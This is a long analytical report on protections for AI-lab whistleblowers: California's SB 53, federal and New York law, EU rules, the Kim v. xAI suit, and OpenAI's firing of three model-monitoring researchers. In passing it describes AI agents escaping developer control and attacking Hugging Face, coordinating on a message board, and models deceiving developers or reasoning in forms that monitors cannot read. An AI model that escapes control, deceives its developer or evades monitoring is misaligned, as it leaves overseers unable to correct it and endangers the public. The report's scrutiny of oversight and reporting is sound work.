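In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a communications firm, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing equity.

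The 82 per cent figure can't support a claim about AI workers in general without good evidence on how many people answered and how the agency recruited them. People who have kept quiet about something that bothers them are probably keener to fill in such a survey. If half of all AI workers had stayed silent at some point, and they were four and a half times as likely to respond as the other half, the survey result would still be 82 per cent.

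The question was also very broad, covering concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it would include an engineer who didn't correct an exaggerated sales figure. Someone who says nothing in a meeting may still tell her manager afterwards. This kind of silence is common outside AI. In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, mostly in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85 per cent said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss.

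AIWI has designed a better survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open only to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI tries to screen out impostors by controlling how people reach the survey and asking questions that only insiders are likely to answer correctly. It plans to publish a report but won't compare companies. Because respondents are still volunteers, the survey will still be more useful for learning why people stay silent than for estimating how many do.

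OpenAI's policy gives the opposite impression from Movchan's survey. The company promises to "expect, value, and protect" disagreement and debate among its staff, but the promise doesn't show how managers actually behave. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not know either when they decide whether to raise their own objections.

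Many AI workers will take a public position when they can do it together. More than 1,100 signed an open letter in July 2026, compared with 13 for "A Right to Warn" two years earlier, though the letters aren't directly comparable. Signing with a thousand others is much less risky than telling your own manager that a launch should be delayed.

People who report problems usually start inside the company. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission showing that 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same 100 whistleblowers, and 20 of them suffered retaliation, retaliation would have affected 19 of the 75 who first reported internally (about 25 per cent) and one of the other 25 (4 per cent). The figures come from different groups, so the real gap could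 be much smaller, but a gap makes sense because a company can retaliate only against someone it knows or suspects has reported.

A more reliable way to measure how often people stay silent would be to start from a known danger and find everyone who had seen signs of it. OpenAI could do this for the Hugging Face attack by asking each person who knew about the message board in May or June whom they told and why they told no one else. Investigators would also hear from people who would never have answered a survey.

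## Laws that protect AI workers who report danger

A company's promise not to retaliate does little to protect an employee who can't enforce it in court. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets some AI workers sue over retaliation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The Act applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, with revenue above $500 million a year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Because California has made these frameworks binding, an employee who sees her company ignoring its framework may now be witnessing a violation of the law.

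### What SB 53 protects

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. AGORA's archived copy of the Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident, including model theft that leads to injury or loss of property, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

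A covered employee can report a violation of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
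- It carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" in the danger, so the law can protect her even if she turns out to be wrong. She can also report a danger before it hurts anyone. San Francisco Public Press misread the Act in reporting that it mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. Most of the listed incidents do involve actual harm, but the list only determines which employees the Act covers.

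California's new AI law protects a covered employee who reports danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her own superiors, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, pointed out that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

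SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block these reports, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could no longer stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. The law doesn't prohibit agreements that stop her from criticizing the company in public, although the "Right to Warn" letter had asked companies to give them up.

Large developers must also run a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made each report monthly, and show the reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least quarterly. They don't have to show a report to an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised some of this, but now that the law requires it, a large developer can't drop it by rewriting a policy.

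The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies some gaps in this process. The Act doesn't define "reasonable", so the company's own lawyers could run the channel, and it doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who wrote a report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore have no claim under the Act if the company identified and dismissed her.

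### Three workers who see the same danger

Suppose a large developer finds that its new model gives expert help in making a dangerous virus. The developer has promised in its published framework not to release such a model until its safeguards pass a test. The safeguards have failed the test, but the head of product plans to release the model on Friday. Three people object to their superiors and lose their jobs.

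SB 53 almost certainly covers the first worker, the safety evaluator who ran the test, because her job is to find such dangers. She can base her report on either the danger itself or the company's violation of its safety framework.

The second is a sales engineer who sets up the model for customers and saw the test result in a shared folder. She probably isn't a covered employee, so SB 53 wouldn't protect her for warning only about the danger. But California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law. She is in a much stronger position if she tells her manager that the release would break the company's published framework than if she says only that the model is dangerous, a difference few sales engineers would know about.

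The third is a contractor who spent six months trying to get around the safeguards and may understand the danger better than anyone. Neither law protects him, because both cover only employees. According to the Institute for Law & AI, AI companies often use contractors for this kind of testing. A contractor who works full time for a single company on a long contract could argue in court that he is an employee, but he would have to risk reporting the danger before knowing whether the court would agree.

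The boundary between the first two workers is also uncertain. "Covered employee" could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of models, or only the few people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. Unless a court decides, employees near the boundary have to guess whether they are covered.

The evaluator's position would be worse if she feared that criminals would use the model to hack hospitals. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, so an attack directed by criminals wouldn't count, however many people it might kill. Like the sales engineer, she would have to rely on the company's violation of its framework for protection.

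Even the framework would not help if the board removed the promise before Friday, because SB 53 lets companies rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

### What happens after retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, an evaluator might lose her job three weeks after her report, in a round of 40 dismissals. If the judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have chosen her regardless, the company would win under an ordinary standard of proof but probably lose under SB 53, because 60 per cent is well short of clear and convincing.

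A worker who sues her company can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues, for instance to get her job back. The judge must consider whether refusing would discourage her colleagues from speaking up, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins the case, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

The Act is less clear about how much money she would get. The Institute for Law & AI expects her to be entitled to damages under existing law. Luskin warns that the Act doesn't specify back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, an omission that will probably lead to further lawsuits. Companies can still require employees to take disputes to private arbitration, so their colleagues may never hear what happened.

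The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. Any real deterrent has to come from the employee's lawsuit, which she has to start after losing her salary.

Even a successful report may not change much, because the Attorney General has no clear power to intervene against a danger that breaks no law. But from January 2027 he must publish anonymized information each year about the reports he has reviewed, which would at least show whether anyone uses the law.

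### Why legislators narrowed the law

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Legislators changed this between 2 and 5 September 2025, about a week before a committee hearing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes cut the maximum penalty for breaking the Act's main rules from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

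Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of the amendments, and his office wouldn't say who had asked for them. The best public explanation came from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. He said AI companies were worried about insiders revealing trade secrets, and that protecting too many people would lead more of them to misuse the law.

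SB 53 protects reports made to government or within the company, but not leaks to the public, so the worry about trade secrets is weak. Whistleblower reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. A contractor without a safe way to report is arguably more likely to go to a journalist.

Gandhi's other concern is more reasonable. A sales engineer is more likely than an evaluator to misunderstand a test result, and someone has to read every report. But the reasonable cause requirement already deals with the worst of the mistaken reports, and a large developer could hire a few more people to handle the rest.

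Wiener called SB 53 a bold step because it protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. San Francisco Public Press found that American laws for aviation, railways and cars already do this, and that they also cover contractors. An expert panel convened by Newsom had recommended the same for AI in June 2025. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, exaggerated when she complained that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk might do. The employee doesn't have to prove her prediction, but she does need good grounds for thinking that an unusual kind of accident could pass a very high threshold.

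### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would avoid most of these problems. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. These workers could report security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public.

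The bill uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which resembles SB 53's wording but sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal whistleblower law has used this test for decades and courts haven't taken it to require a catastrophe. The evaluator could report her fears about hospitals without having to work out whether a human would direct the attack.

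Workers couldn't sign away their rights under the bill, and companies couldn't use an arbitration agreement to keep a dispute out of court. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department took too long to decide. Remedies would include reinstatement, back pay and damages. Workers would have six years to file a claim. But the bill doesn't offer rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, so someone with millions of dollars in shares would still have a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

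In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. If neither the bill nor the amendment becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

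### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law. That law already protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person, and it extends to contractors. This is how the three workers would fare if they reported the virus:

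| Worker | California: reports the danger | California: reports the broken framework | New York: reports the danger | Federal bill: reports the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Sales engineer | Probably not | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor | Not unless a court treats him as an employee | Not unless a court treats him as an employee | Probably protected | Protected |

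Connecticut has passed a narrower law than California's. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes it as focused on internal channels for reporting risk and on whistleblower protections. This could help an evaluator who wants her own company to listen. But a law focused on reporting gives workers fewer violations to report. The sales engineer, for example, benefited from California's rule that companies must follow their frameworks.

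The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, board members and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Protecting relatives matters in an industry where both partners in a couple often work for AI companies. If a worker shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. She can sometimes go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time. The directive covers breaches of EU law, and from August 2026 these include breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has also had an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The directive's protections are binding, whereas the EU Code of Practice lists non-retaliation only as an optional indicator of a healthy risk culture. But an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle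 to use these protections against an American employer.

### The first lawsuits

No lawsuit based on SB 53's whistleblower sections appears to have become public by early December 2026. In the closest case, engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in June. NDTV's *Elon Musk's XAI Accused Of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* reports Kim's claims that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and Kim's supervisor, rejected his proposals for safeguards and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

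Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports Kim's claim that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway" and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Kim also says Musk had wanted proper safety testing and had to intervene. These are Kim's allegations, and neither company had commented when the reports appeared.

xAI dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely on older California law. That probably explains why his complaint argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. Under the general whistleblower law, he can't just show that he warned of danger. SB 53 might not have helped him much anyway. He led work on research tools, so xAI could have argued that he wasn't a covered employee, and his complaints about Grok's hateful posts would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

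California brought a much larger case on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of "safety and accountability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), and pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

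Bonta's claims are for public nuisance and unfair business practices. SB 53's incident-reporting rules would have been a harder basis for the case, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and the Hugging Face attack apparently killed or injured no one. OpenAI could still have had to report the attack if the agents' attempts to deceive the company met the Act's test.

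The suit could help answer questions that OpenAI's reports left open, though it isn't about retaliation. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material. A court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including those showing who approved the restart on 7 July.

### Does any law make an executive answerable?

Kim's complaint is largely about one executive's decisions, but he sued the companies. California likewise sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. SB 53 also penalizes the company. A large developer that breaks its own framework, makes a materially false statement about it or fails to report a critical safety incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. The law does not require any officer to sign the framework or explain a failure to follow it.

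An earlier bill by Wiener, SB 1047, would have required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires companies to describe their "internal governance practices" but doesn't require them to put a named person in charge.

Elsewhere in the United States, the new duties also fall mainly on companies. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which could reveal who ignored a rule but would not in themselves penalize that person.

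In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make companies publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent checks (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft it came from would have fined companies up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Those fines would have been far larger than SB 53's penalties, but they would still have fallen on the company.

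The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state protections, because the version introduced in July would replace state laws on frontier safety. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite that would override only less strict state laws. Three House members released an outline of a separate SAFE AI bill in November.

SB 53's quarterly reports may do the most to hold individuals accountable. British bankers pleaded ignorance after the financial crisis, but a director who received the evaluator's warning in March can't easily do the same in June. Shareholders of many American companies can sue directors who ignore serious warnings, though they rarely win. Boeing's directors faced such a suit after two 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no regular system for hearing about safety. Insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it in 2021.

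California could go further by borrowing from American accounting law, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The state could require AI companies to name an executive who certifies each year that the company followed its safety framework and lists any exceptions. The penalties could be much milder than prison. Before signing, that executive would have a personal reason to find out what the evaluator, the sales engineer and the contractor knew.

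## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and two of them say OpenAI objected to conversations with outside safety experts that were part of their work. In a retaliation case, a court has to decide whether a company dismissed someone for breaking a rule or for warning about a danger, and that is unusually hard to decide here.

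### From a leak to three dismissals

The three worked on monitoring OpenAI's models, which write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI's staff had used this written reasoning to find out how the agents attacked Hugging Face. Over the summer, people in the industry were discussing new designs that could reason for longer and write down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one.

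Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed, after getting permission to talk to him about it. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the records.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

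NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reported that the Journal broke the news and the researchers said nothing publicly for about a week. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they denied being The Information's source and asked the company to keep its promise to host outside assessors. They also asked it to keep its models monitorable and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

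### What each side says

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. The company said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what they described in their letter. It promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

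The researchers say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each of them remembers hearing a different reason:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details | Talking to METR was his job | The terms of his role, and any messages that METR and OpenAI still have |
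| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had permission and took out the secrets first | The permission, and the version Greenblatt received |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive | Her requests to the IT department, and the access logs |

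In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

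OpenAI has not said publicly which of the three did what. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the email access itself, which makes Wang's case more puzzling. Perhaps the company objected to something Wang did with an email, but Wang says she didn't share the contents with anyone.

The two sides hardly disagree about what OpenAI should do next. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by thezvi that is critical of OpenAI, reports that a research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

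### Did they break a clear rule?

An investigator applying the just-culture test for culpability would have to judge the three researchers separately, starting with whether each knew the rule and could have followed it.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns makes it misconduct to give confidential information to outsiders without permission. The policy alone doesn't settle Korbak's case, because METR needed some confidential information to investigate the attack and he was there to help. If he used Signal to explain a log file to Greenblatt, he was doing his job but using the wrong app. If he described the design of an unreleased model unrelated to the attack, he should have known he was going too far.

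OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. One strong reason to object to disappearing messages is that several states had asked OpenAI in August to preserve documents after the attack, so missing messages between its own liaison and an investigator could have looked like destroyed evidence. OpenAI hasn't given this reason publicly, though, and Korbak says people throughout Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as a basic security practice. If most of his colleagues used them too, OpenAI should have told everyone to stop before firing anyone for it. The loss of the messages may also hurt both sides, since they could have shown what the researchers shared and what they left out.

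Balesni's case is difficult even on his own account, because it is hard to write about model designs without revealing anything confidential. If he had urged companies to agree within weeks to avoid a particular design, Greenblatt could have guessed that OpenAI was already working on it, even if Balesni had named no OpenAI project. The permission he received therefore matters a lot. If an executive had read the proposal and let him send it, Balesni did nothing wrong. If the executive had only approved a general conversation about monitoring, Balesni may have gone too far without meaning to.

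OpenAI also had a safety reason to keep such designs secret. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's story "confused", but he worried about starting a race among companies to build models that nobody can monitor. Leaking the technique could have helped competitors copy it.

Wang says she made an honest mistake and reported it herself. If her account is accurate, firing her taught her colleagues that it is safer to close the email and say nothing. The access logs could contradict her account, for instance by showing that she had searched the executive's inbox for particular names.

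OpenAI's security staff questioned other employees in the same inquiry, and some of them may also have used Signal with outsiders. If those employees kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently.

Dismissal would be proportionate for someone who knowingly gave away the design of Astra, but it seems excessive for an employee who used the wrong app or misjudged what to cut from a draft. OpenAI could have issued a written warning, taken the person off the work with METR, or cut their access to model designs. The company says it forgives good-faith mistakes, so it presumably thinks each of the three did something worse, but it hasn't explained what.

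### What a court would ask

California's SB 53 would probably cover all three researchers if they worked in the state, because their job was to keep models from getting around monitoring.

Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt wouldn't count as protected reports, because neither is a government authority or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. Their arguments inside OpenAI might count. Korbak had complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, and all three say they had raised concerns about the new designs. But a judge could see a proposal for the whole industry as a contribution to a policy debate rather than a report of a specific and substantial danger.

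If a court accepted that the three had made protected reports, and that these contributed to the firings, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. It would have to produce the policies, any surviving messages, and its records of how it treated other staff, because saying that trust had broken down would not be enough. By the end of November, no lawsuit by the three appeared to have become public. If they have to go to arbitration, the evidence may never be made public.

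### Why outsiders can't settle the motive

All three researchers were critics, which looks bad for OpenAI. Wang had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

But most people who talk to outside safety groups worry about safety. Suppose 40 OpenAI employees were in regular contact with such groups, and 36 of them had criticized the company. If OpenAI had picked three of the 40 at random, there would have been about a 72 per cent chance that all three were critics. Comparing how critics and non-critics fared after doing the same thing would be more informative, but only OpenAI has the records to do that.

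Korbak's post also included some evidence in OpenAI's favour. He said he was very happy that he was allowed to write it, so the company evidently tolerated a good deal of public criticism. However, he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about METR. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. That dispute could have made Korbak unwelcome, or given OpenAI an honest reason to worry about what he was telling METR.

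Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information. Aschenbrenner said in an interview that June that he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that it fired him, rather than warning him, because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

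Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also disliked how he had discussed policy with outsiders, including a think tank. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi writes that several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such conversations were normal at the company.

This closely resembles Balesni's story. Both cases could be explained by a company using leaks as a pretext for getting rid of critics, or by safety researchers often underestimating how much they are giving away. Izmailov doesn't fit the first explanation very well, because he had already moved from the Superalignment team to work on reasoning.

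The 2024 case may also help explain why OpenAI said so little in 2026. In thezvi's view, the company looked worse after it told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done.

Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who opposed ChatGPT's erotica feature, lost her job in January 2026. Her case was different because the charge against her, that she discriminated against a male colleague, had nothing to do with safety. She denies the charge, and an investigator could find out whether it was true without having an opinion on the feature. But even if it were true, OpenAI might have given a second chance to an executive who supported the launch.

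In Korbak's and Balesni's cases, the alleged offence and the safety work may consist of the same messages. OpenAI and the two researchers could therefore sincerely disagree about whether the company fired them for careless handling of secrets or for doing safety work.

### What followed

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. Some former OpenAI employees criticized the company publicly, and thezvi noted that current employees had not commented. They may have been afraid, or just careful about a dispute whose facts they didn't know.

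*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, though such a letter has no legal force.

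The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, executives overruling staff was a bigger problem before the attack than staff keeping quiet.

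The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop its plans for outside assessors, but on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms restrict informal contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

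According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These terms make the rules clearer, as the researchers had asked, but mostly by restricting what staff may do. An engineer who isn't on the approved list can't talk to Apollo about her work without OpenAI finding out, even though she might be the person who noticed the agents' message board in May. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. A list made in advance is unlikely to include everyone who saw those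 incidents.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Under that rule, Korbak could have discussed the attack freely, while Balesni would have known he needed specific permission for his proposal. OpenAI could adopt the same rule and add that nobody can lose their job for following written advice on what they may share.

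### How to make such a decision credible

OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing its model designs or other employees' conduct. A reviewer from outside the company could see that evidence and publish only the conclusions. For a future case, a fair procedure might look like this:

1. OpenAI suspends the employee on full pay and cuts off their access. This limits further leaks immediately, so the company can take its time over the dismissal.
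2. It gives the employee a written charge that identifies the rule, the information and the dates, and allows time for a reply.
3. If investigators need to search a personal phone, an outside lawyer does it and passes on only what is relevant to the charge. Otherwise OpenAI's security staff might discover that the employee had been writing to the Attorney General.
4. The reviewer compares the case with how OpenAI treated other staff who did similar things, whatever their opinions.
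5. The reviewer decides whether the evidence supports the charge and whether dismissal would be excessive, before it takes effect.

The reviewer could be a retired judge whom both the board's safety committee and the employee accept. Nobody who had argued with the employee about the underlying safety question should take part in the decision. In Korbak's case, that rule would have excluded Glaese from the decision, though it isn't publicly known whether she was involved.

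Nuclear plants already do something like this. Since 2005, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has advised plant owners to have senior managers review serious disciplinary action before it is taken. The managers check whether the action is retaliation and whether it could frighten colleagues into silence, as even justified punishment can.

Staff also need a safe way to talk to the reviewer. OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation after its board fired Altman in 2023. The investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal, and he returned to the board. But employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

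An employee who expects to be fired could invent a safety concern to get this extra protection. The simplest way to prevent this is to offer the same review to everyone accused of mishandling information, so that nobody gains by inventing a concern. Each case would cost OpenAI a few weeks' pay and some legal fees, which it can easily afford.

OpenAI could still commission a review of the October dismissals. The three researchers have already discussed their cases in public, and if they consented, their privacy would no longer be a reason for silence. The reviewer could publish a page on each of them, saying which rule they broke, if any, whether they knew they were breaking it, and whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs.
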